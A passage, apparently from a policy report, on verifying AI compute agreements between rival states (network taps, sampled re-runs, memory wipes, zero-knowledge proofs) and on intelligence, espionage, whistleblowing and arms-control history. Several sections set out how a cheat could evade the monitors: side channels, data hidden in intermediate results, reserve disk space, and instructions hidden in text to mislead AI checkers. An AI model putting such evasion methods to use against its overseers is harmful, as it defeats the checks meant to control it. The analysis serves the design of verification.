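Inspectors could also record everything that enters and leaves the racks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes how this might work between two hostile states. A tap on each fibre-optic cable would hash the passing data and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner would see the same hashes and recalculate them to check that the tap wasn't sending anything else. The owner would keep the original data or be able to reproduce them in case the inspectors asked for a sample.

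With this record, the owner couldn't later change its account of the data. If inspectors asked about a particular minute, the owner would have to produce data matching that minute's hashes. The hashes wouldn't show whether the data were lawful, and the taps wouldn't stop the chips from doing secret work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains that taps on the outside links mainly make it hard to get the results of secret work out.

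A cheat might bypass the cables, for example by sending data as radio waves or as vibrations in the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, jamming, sensors and inspections could limit these channels to a few kilobits a second, with components costing less than 1 per cent as much as the equipment they protect. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system. At one kilobit a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 100-kilobyte file describing a new training method would take 13 minutes.

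### Re-running a random sample

To check that the recorded answers came from an approved model, inspectors would choose some at random and run the model again on the same inputs. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest re-run can produce a different word. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the owner log details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled together, so that inspectors could reproduce the exact arithmetic. The owner could also use software that always gives the same result. A commenter on the Plan A assessment pointed out that the company Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5 per cent for this.

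One question in the assessment was how inspectors would recognise training if its code was deliberately confusing. Plan A's side replied that inspectors wouldn't have to, because they would only check whether one of the models or programs on an approved list reproduced the recorded answer.

The checking machines would still handle the owner's secrets. The owner may fear a leak if the inspectors supply them, and the inspectors may doubt the results if the owner does. The working draft proposes using at least three sets of machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only if they all agree.

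Random sampling keeps the cost down. If inspectors re-run a fraction p of all computations, the probability that n violations all escape is (1 − p)^n:

| Number of violations | 0.1% re-run | 1% re-run | 10% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Checking even 1 per cent of a data centre's computations would almost certainly expose an owner who cheated a thousand times, but would probably miss one who cheated once. Sampling therefore works well for detecting forbidden training, which takes a huge number of computations, but badly for detecting a single forbidden request, such as one for help with a weapon. If re-running a computation took ten times as much computing as the original, inspectors' machines with 1 per cent of the site's computing power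 could check only 0.1 per cent of its work.

If inspectors check 3,000 recorded computations at random and find no violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that violations made up less than 0.1 per cent of all the recorded computations. If the computations are all about the same size, a site with 100,000 chips could still be doing almost as much secret work as 100 chips can do.

The calculation also depends on demanding assumptions. The owner must be unable to predict which computations the inspectors will choose, and a re-run must always expose a violation. If re-runs expose only half of violations, a 1 per cent sample is no better than a 0.5 per cent sample whose re-runs expose them all. Above all, every computation must be in the record, because inspectors can't select one that isn't. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), which presents a way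 to make answers exactly repeatable, stresses that a sample gives a probability of detection, not proof. Re-running everything would give an exact comparison but take as much computing as the original work.

Honest owners will sometimes fail a check because of harmless faults. A cheating owner could blame a failed check on such a fault, so both sides would need to agree beforehand how to investigate failures.

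### Wiping memory

Secret work that never appears in the network traffic has to be stored in the racks. Inspectors could make it harder for that work to build up by regularly forcing the owner to erase all memory and reload only approved models. These wipes would work well alongside slow network links. If a rack needs 28 hours to send a full update, a daily wipe would interrupt it before it finished, and a wipe every six hours would let the rack send only about a fifth of it.

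Inspectors can check that a machine's memory has been wiped without trusting the owner's machines. They send a starting number, and the machine has to use it to calculate enough new data to fill all its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly in time must have stored the new data, which leaves no room for the old.

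In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design reports early memory-wiping tests. The firm filled a single one-terabyte disk, which took about 95 minutes because the disk slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. From this, it estimated 24 hours for an Nvidia GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage. People have quoted that estimate as the time it took to wipe a rack, but the firm didn't wipe one. Excluding disks, it estimated 43 minutes for one tray of GB200 chips. The firm had to correct its original results because they left out part of the security requirement.

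The Plan A contributor suggested keeping disks outside the racks, so that only the faster memory would need wiping. A 43-minute wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the chips' working time if done daily, or 12 per cent if done every six hours. With the disks inside, a daily wipe would leave no time for anything else. A wipe might also miss some disk space. The assessment calculated from the firm's figures that a full rack could hold more than 100 terabytes in reserve areas, enough for many copies of a large model, and an owner might reach those areas by altering the disks' internal software. Moving the disks out would solve this bigger security problem as well as save time.

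### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could use one to prove that a particular approved model had produced a particular answer, and inspectors wouldn't need a trusted machine or any access to the model. But producing the proof is very slow. In one test cited in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. The model itself would need roughly half a second, so the proof took about 1,600 times as long. The Plan A assessment measured an overhead of more than a million times the original computation, but it used tiny models and reproduced the chips' rounding exactly, which adds to the overhead.

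Its author argued that proofs might be acceptable even if they took a million times as much computing power as the original work, because inspectors could demand them afterwards for a random sample. An owner that set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before inspectors caught one. The author first thought these could carry only a few gigabytes of hidden information.

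The Plan A contributor admitted overlooking random sampling, but had heard from specialists that each proof must also cover all the text before the token. For a typical conversation of 10,000 tokens, that could require another 10,000 times as much computation. The author replied that the owner could hash the model's intermediate results as the model ran and prove only the latest step. Working this out showed that the original estimate of a few gigabytes was too low. Each false step could hide about 30 kilobytes in those intermediate results, for a total of about 30 terabytes.

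Thirty terabytes could hold 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model. One rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about five weeks to send that much, while 100 such racks could do it in just over eight hours. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect secrets better than re-running computations does, but inspectors couldn't rely on them alone, because proof programs have contained errors that let false statements through.

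### Could all this work within a few years?

Some of the work has begun. Amodo Design is building a pilot system to record and re-run the work of one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing has a government-funded team trying to defeat the monitoring equipment on its H100 servers, and the team will publish what it finds even if the equipment fails. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

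These are small trials, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that testing against determined attackers is among the least developed parts of the field. One target of the 18-month project is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month. Power readings can also mislead inspectors. The Plan A assessment describes a test in which Claude Fable was asked to train a small model so that a graph of the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Claude produced a recognisable outline while actually training the model.

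Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, and called a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Both versions of Harack and colleagues' scheme need such a centre. Their forecast also depends on governments paying for the work and letting inspectors in, so it is mainly a claim about what states could do.

The forecast is most believable for sites that only run approved text models, because the methods make up for one another's weaknesses there. Slow links limit what can get out, wipes limit what can build up inside, and re-runs check the remaining traffic. Sites that are allowed to train models need fast internal links, so inspectors could not rely on slow links there and would have far more data to record.

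Even reliable monitoring might be too slow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, a violator could gain a decisive lead in the days it took to detect the violation. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. Most of the methods above check samples after the work is done, so inspectors would have to check them much sooner.

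### What inspectors still wouldn't know about capability

If everything worked, inspectors would know which models a site had run, but they could still be wrong about what those models could do. Baker and colleagues point out that states might confirm that a model stayed below a limit on compute or test scores without knowing whether the limit addressed the real danger. Scher and Thiergart add that tests of AI models are still too immature to establish many important properties, even when inspectors are sure they have the right model.

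Better instructions or tools can also make an approved model more capable, and its owner can use it for forbidden work. The working draft treats this as the hardest violation to detect, because the model, the chips and the amount of traffic may all look normal. Inspectors would have to understand the text itself, so the draft suggests having AI systems check samples for forbidden uses. These systems would sometimes misjudge what they read, and a cheat could hide instructions in the text to mislead them.

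AI research is the most troublesome case. A site forbidden to train any model could still run thousands of copies of an approved model to design new training methods. The results would leave the building as ordinary text, and the owner could test them elsewhere.

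## What can spies and insiders reveal about secret plans?

Inspectors may know exactly which AI models a data centre runs and what a state or company could do with them, but not what it has decided to do. People talk and write about a decision well before anyone acts on it, so to learn about intentions, monitors have to recruit people who know the plans, intercept their messages, read their files, or hope that an insider speaks up.

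Satellite images and chip counts reveal little about a cluster's purpose, because the same cluster can serve a chatbot company, a weapons laboratory or both. Purchase records can leave the purpose unclear too. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* describes a 2025 study by the security firm Recorded Future, which often found records of the Chinese military buying generative AI models and servers but couldn't always tell what the buyers would do with them. China had also tightened control over such records in the previous two years. One patent application from a Chinese military research academy was more revealing, since it described training a model on several kinds of intelligence and using it to draft operational plans. But a patent application doesn't show that any commander adopted the idea.

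A government can build a large cluster before its leaders agree on what it is for. In that case there is no plan to find, and even a spy in the cabinet room could report only that the leaders hadn't decided.

### What each kind of intelligence can add

| Source | What it could reveal about an AI programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | What leaders have decided, and why | Slow to recruit; may lie, or know only a small part |
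| Intercepted communications | Orders, arguments and worries in people's own words | Encryption; careful people meet in person |
| Cyber access | Code, test results, training logs and internal plans | The target may discover it or leave false files |
| Financial records | Chip rentals, unusual hiring, shell companies | Show spending but seldom its purpose |
| Open publications | Methods, official policy, who works with whom | A secret project doesn't publish |

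Intelligence services have used most of these against secret weapons programmes. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A nuclear programme needs mines, reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites can photograph once an informant reveals where they are. An informant's report of a new AI training method may not lead analysts to any site they could photograph.

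Open publications are easy to underrate. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020 and found that the most useful early warnings of Covid-19 had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, according to Fortune (2023). They saw little sign that secret collection had given policymakers anything valuable. Published policy can also reveal a government's aims. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese leaders talked less than Americans did about a race to human-level AI, and more about industry. They wanted AI to be a $100 billion business by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy. These goals are good evidence of what most of China's AI spending is for, but they don't rule out a secret military project.

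A halt in publication can also be a clue to a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. This clue is much weaker for AI, because leading developers already keep their best methods from competitors. A well-known researcher who stops publishing has most likely taken a job at a company.

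### Why DeepSeek surprised Washington

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best-known test of how well American agencies follow foreign AI, and by most accounts they did badly. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agencies were "caught off guard". He also said they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was still quite low, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

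DeepSeek had operated openly. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, notes that Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company since 2023, including its ambition to build human-level AI and the size of a new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Its home city, Hangzhou, ran the country's largest scheme for helping AI developers pay for computing, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

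Those signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, as The Cipher Brief concedes, because many other Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders and flattering press. Outsiders also can't rule out that analysts wrote a good secret warning and nobody acted on it. Many senior officials were surprised, though, which suggests that no clear warning reached them.

In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025), who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, blamed a shortage of expertise. He told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. The government had no analysis of its own ready, so its first reaction rested entirely on the company's account of its achievements. Fist wanted a standing team of people who had worked on frontier models and could estimate an unreleased foreign model's capabilities from research papers, code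 and other clues.

American officials had also been relying on a domestic company's account. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and others that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Fist judged DeepSeek's most impressive work to be about eight months behind the best American models. If he was right, OpenAI had not exaggerated its lead, and officials were instead surprised by which company had come so close and how little it seemed to have spent.

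DeepSeek is a fairly easy test because the company published its methods and wanted attention. A state that hid a similar team would leave analysts no press profiles, papers or public chatbot to work from.

### Official assessments since then

Later American statements have been firmer about China's rank in AI and its ties to the military than about its unreleased systems. In 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to, according to OODA Loop. Only intelligence could support such a claim about purpose, but the official spoke anonymously and outsiders can't check the evidence. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in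 new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief reports that, according to the assessment, China also aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, an aim that Beijing has itself announced.

Chinese companies have continued to surprise people. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 startled Silicon Valley in July 2026 by ranking third in the world on one index, though it had dropped to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). In November, after a seven-month investigation that included classified briefings, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which an American developer had found could build complete cyberattack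 tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public only five months earlier. The most striking evidence in the public part of the investigation therefore came from a private company's tests of a model that anyone could download.

Congress and the White House have tried to organise the work better. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how fast American agencies and rivals such as China were adopting AI. The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would give the agencies a chief AI officer and improve their use of open sources. The Senate version, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would start a three-year pilot at the National Security Agency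 (NSA) for sharing threat information with frontier developers. It would also require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licensed an export of AI technology. None of the Senate bill's eleven sections on AI requires a regular estimate of foreign programmes' progress, although its classified annex could fund one.

### How exposed the leading developers are

American developers worry more about spies getting in than about their own government's view of China. The consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying their security and reported bleak findings in 2025. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the researchers visited a large data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialised in cyberespionage. They heard of one attack on a top company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual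 property. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could let an attacker steal a model. The researcher said staff had reported one of them on an internal chat channel, but the company had left it unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated. Outsiders can't judge who was right because the public version of the report leaves out the details.

Researchers at the think tank RAND have defined five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They range from keeping out amateurs to withstanding the best state organisations, which may employ more than 1,000 people and spend years on one target. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how such an organisation might simultaneously break into the network, recruit staff, tamper with hardware and measure a building's electromagnetic emissions.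 Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who handle the weights directly. But he knows of no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it.

Insiders are harder to guard against than hackers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Over about a year, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service, as Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* explains. The department called it the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China (The Washington Times, 2026).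 One conviction doesn't show how common such theft is, since a careful spy would not be prosecuted.

Stricter vetting would make it harder to hire AI researchers. By some measures, nearly half of the top ones come originally from China, and a full background check can take months or years. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the NSA began monitoring all staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. A company could adopt both measures without excluding anyone by origin, though its researchers might prefer to work somewhere less strict.

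Shared data centres also give spies an opening. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate that facilities where several companies rent space hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer's servers may stand inches from a Chinese tenant's, and a technician with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component. Two Biden-era rules that would have helped, one on identifying cloud customers and one on how companies store weights, have effectively been abandoned. Sharing could also help American spies in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies are renting and building data centres too.

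### Open and closed societies

China can probably learn about American AI programmes more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. AI Frontiers argues that American laboratories are easier to infiltrate because their security is lax and the law limits government surveillance of citizens. Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which can monitor their staff far more freely. American developers and officials also publish a great deal, so a Chinese analyst can read METR's findings on Anthropic, OpenAI's training record and the minutes of congressional hearings without recruiting anyone. At a July 2026 hearing, former officials complained that efforts to stop foreign spies had fallen far behind. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from those efforts after 2001 (Defense One's *Spies are targeting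 US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026)).

China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make up for some of this. American testers can examine them for as long as they like without the developer's consent, whereas Chinese testers can use the best American models only through a service that the owner controls. But testers can't learn from a released model what its developer has kept back, or what the army has built by training the same model further on secret data.

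The offset may also shrink. Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties under national security law for stealing AI technology. If Beijing limits access, American analysts will lose their best evidence about Chinese capabilities as the models become more important to monitor.

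### When monitoring looks like theft

A spy who can read a rival's training logs can find out how far the rival has got, and the same access may lead to the code, research notes and weights. AI Frontiers warns that states might use monitoring to catch up, and a state that finds an intruder in its network cannot know whether the intruder came to measure its progress or to copy its work. The intruder may not know either, because the agency that wanted a progress estimate could later pass the files to a domestic company.

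The amount of data an intruder takes gives the victim some evidence of the intruder's purpose. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about a terabyte, so a developer that detects a terabyte being copied out can be fairly sure the intruder is stealing the model. But a description of a new training method may be no longer than a progress report, so the victim can't tell from size alone which of the two was taken.

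Distillation is similarly ambiguous, because someone who only wanted to measure an American model would also collect its outputs and study how it reasons. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling leading American models. The American government nevertheless treats the campaigns as theft. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused mainly Chinese groups of extracting American models on an industrial scale, although it added that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities (*China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

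Developers who respond by locking everything down will also be harder to monitor. If an American company reached RAND's fifth level, Chinese spies could no longer steal its weights, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the company was keeping to an agreed limit. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying because it reassured both of them. This was easier to tolerate then because a photograph of a missile silo didn't help anyone build a missile. A state that wants to reassure its rival about its AI would do better to offer the narrow checks that inspectors are developing, which are meant to confirm compliance without revealing methods.

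### Planted information and false modesty

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to seem further behind than it is. AI Frontiers suggests that China might release false information for this purpose, perhaps with help from AI. A government that wants to deter an enemy, or a company that wants investors, may exaggerate its progress instead. Exaggeration is easier to expose than concealment, because sceptics can ask to test a system only if its owner says it exists.

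Planted rumours can make spies' reports much less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project. Their spies would report a real project 30 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 2 per cent of the time when none existed. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real project, and the spies would give 30 correct reports and 18 false ones. A report would therefore raise the chance of a real project to about 63 per cent. If the rival planted enough rumours to raise the rate of false reports from 2 to 10 per cent, there would be 90 false reports, and a report would raise the chance to only 25 per cent. In either case, hearing nothing would lower the chance only to 7 or 8 per cent, because the spies miss most real projects.

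Analysts can guard against deception by comparing sources that a deceiver would find hard to coordinate. An informant's claim that a secret cluster exists is more believable if customs data show missing chips and a bank has paid for an unexplained substation. Comparing sources is less likely to expose a state that understates its capabilities, because the state can hide progress in algorithms without having to explain any missing equipment.

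### Whistleblowers

A state can hide a cluster from satellites but not from the people who run it. To encourage those people to report it, Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels, asylum that covers the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

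Existing protections are narrower. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's AI Office has accepted anonymous tips since November 2025. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees across the industry who report AI security failings. If the covert project were American, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill could also matter, because it would give inspectors general seven days to tell would-be whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies how to approach Congress without breaking secrecy rules.

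Rewards would need a source of money other than fines. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a reward on the American securities model would be at most $300,000, which is less than many leading researchers earn in a year. A foreign government running a secret project would pay no fine, so its rivals would have to fund the reward.

The number of people who know about a project matters as much as the incentives. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

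| People who know | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Practically certain | 86% |

A team of 20 could easily keep its secret for years. If fear of harsh punishment makes each person a tenth as likely to speak, a team of 200 is about as likely to keep its secret as a team of 20 without that fear. Authoritarian governments can threaten an employee's relatives as well as the employee, and their citizens have no free press or independent court to turn to. A Chinese law against leaking AI technology would probably also cover someone who revealed a dangerous project.

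The table is optimistic because people's choices aren't independent. A secret project would select loyal staff and tell most of them very little. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and most had no idea what they were making. The American public learned of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, but Stalin knew much earlier because a few scientists who understood the work, such as Klaus Fuchs, were passing him its secrets. A rival's spies may likewise learn of a secret project long before any regulator does.

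Scher suggests ways to reach people who would never volunteer information. Organisations could regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way. Anyone hiding such research would then need several people to lie in writing, and a refusal to sign would be a warning. He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project, so that real recruiters would struggle to find anyone who trusted them.

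A whistleblower can also be wrong or be working for a rival. Investigators need documents or a site they can inspect before they treat one person's account as proof.

### Project RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence officers around the world to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB had few sources close to American or British leaders, so it tried to infer their intentions from what officers could see on the street.

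Much of what is known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence and copied the instructions. In 1983 Moscow told the London office to count the lit windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence and other government buildings outside working hours. It also told the office to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid, and for hints that church leaders and bankers had been warned in advance.

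Most of these signs had innocent explanations. Lights might be on because of a budget deadline or the cleaners. To interpret a sign, the KGB needed to know how often it appeared in ordinary weeks and how much more likely it was before an attack. The KGB also needed signs that would count against an attack, but its instructions concentrated on evidence for one.

The reporting system made this worse. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London didn't believe that an attack was coming, but they sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then read the reports as confirmation. AI could reproduce this fault. Zoe Haver, who wrote the Recorded Future study, warns that a model trained on Chinese intelligence reports would absorb the Communist Party ideology they often contain.

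The KGB also had a computer model, described in a secret 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board. It used some 40,000 weighted factors to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials wanted at least 60 percent, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45 percent. That could explain why Soviet leaders felt vulnerable, but it was not evidence that Ronald Reagan had decided to attack them. Similarly, an estimate of a rival's share of the world's AI chips is not evidence of what the rival has decided to do.

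American analysts made the opposite mistake about Moscow. They could photograph Soviet forces in detail, yet a May 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The 1990 review judged this conclusion overconfident. Historians still dispute how close Soviet leaders came to acting on their fears during a NATO exercise in November 1983, but Gordievsky's reports had persuaded the British government that the fears were genuine.

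## What do earlier arms treaties show about hidden programmes?

Governments can rely less on spies if they agree to limit a weapon and let each other check compliance. They have seldom done so, and some of the treaties they signed failed to reveal large secret programmes. Most of the successful treaties limited things that were hard to hide, or that monitors could measure without learning much else.

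### Why states refuse inspections

Arms races cost both sides money that a treaty would save, yet states rarely sign one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an honest state refuses inspections because inspectors looking for banned missiles would also see how well a base was defended, and could tell the people planning an attack. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because an honest state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

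A workable treaty therefore has to reveal enough to catch a cheat without making the inspected state much easier to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm secretly and the other watches it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state can be trusted to keep the deal only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is what the cheat would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

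Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 39 per cent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, they need at least a 94 per cent chance of noticing it. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but the same reasoning applies to it. If AI systems took over much of AI research, a covert project might succeed sooner, and a treaty would need far better monitoring.

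Too much openness can also undermine a treaty. If inspections give the inspecting state too great an advantage, it will gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. No treaty is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

The great powers limited large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. They couldn't agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had promised to help defend France, and the French would have learned how little help it could give.

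American and Soviet negotiators later found a way round the problem for medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. For the 1987 treaty, it devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Researchers are now developing data-centre checks with the same aim.

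Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problems matter. Coe and Vaynman's model therefore goes too far as a description of real governments when it predicts that states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing useful to an enemy. Such inspections would remove one reason for refusing, but a government might have others.

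### Two tests for dual-use technology

Nearly everything that states have tried to limit has civilian uses too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, that access will expose many unrelated secrets.

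For the first test, Vaynman and Volpe consider what the technology looks like, how developers make it, where they deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. For the second, they consider its range of uses and its cost. They apply both tests to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with few information problems | Warships, aircraft, artillery: treaties that relied on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
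| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970: almost no treaties |

Missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets took off from large, well-known launch centres, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the rockets. Both changes probably mattered, since better satellites would have had no silos to count if the missiles had stayed at shared launch sites.

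Spacecraft became harder to limit because, by the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom-right category, which they call the "dead zone". Military AI will probably differ from civilian AI only in its code, and showing that code could also expose the secrets of the many other systems that use AI. They suggest that states make rules about behaviour instead of capabilities, although states would then discover violations only after the damage was done. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent reported an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, which would be a rule of this kind.

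Their data don't directly test a treaty on AI chips, because they left out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the technologies they left out would also fall into the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the lack of treaties doesn't show that monitoring was impossible.

### The missile gap

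In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to their fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

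Analysts had detected Soviet missile tests but found few bases. They estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. In June 1961 a national intelligence estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September the agencies had many more photographs from the first spy satellites, and they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The true number at the main operational base was about four, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

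The analysts wrongly inferred what the Soviet Union had decided to do from evidence of what it could do, namely a successful test and an estimate of industrial capacity. An analyst who counts a rival's chips and assumes they are all training one enormous model would make the same mistake.

Until 1960, American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so failing to find missile bases was weak evidence that none existed. It became strong evidence once satellites could cover the likely areas. Bases for the first Soviet missile were also easier to spot, because the missile was so large that it needed a railway and a huge launch pad. A small AI site has no such conspicuous features, so failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

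### The Soviet biological weapons programme

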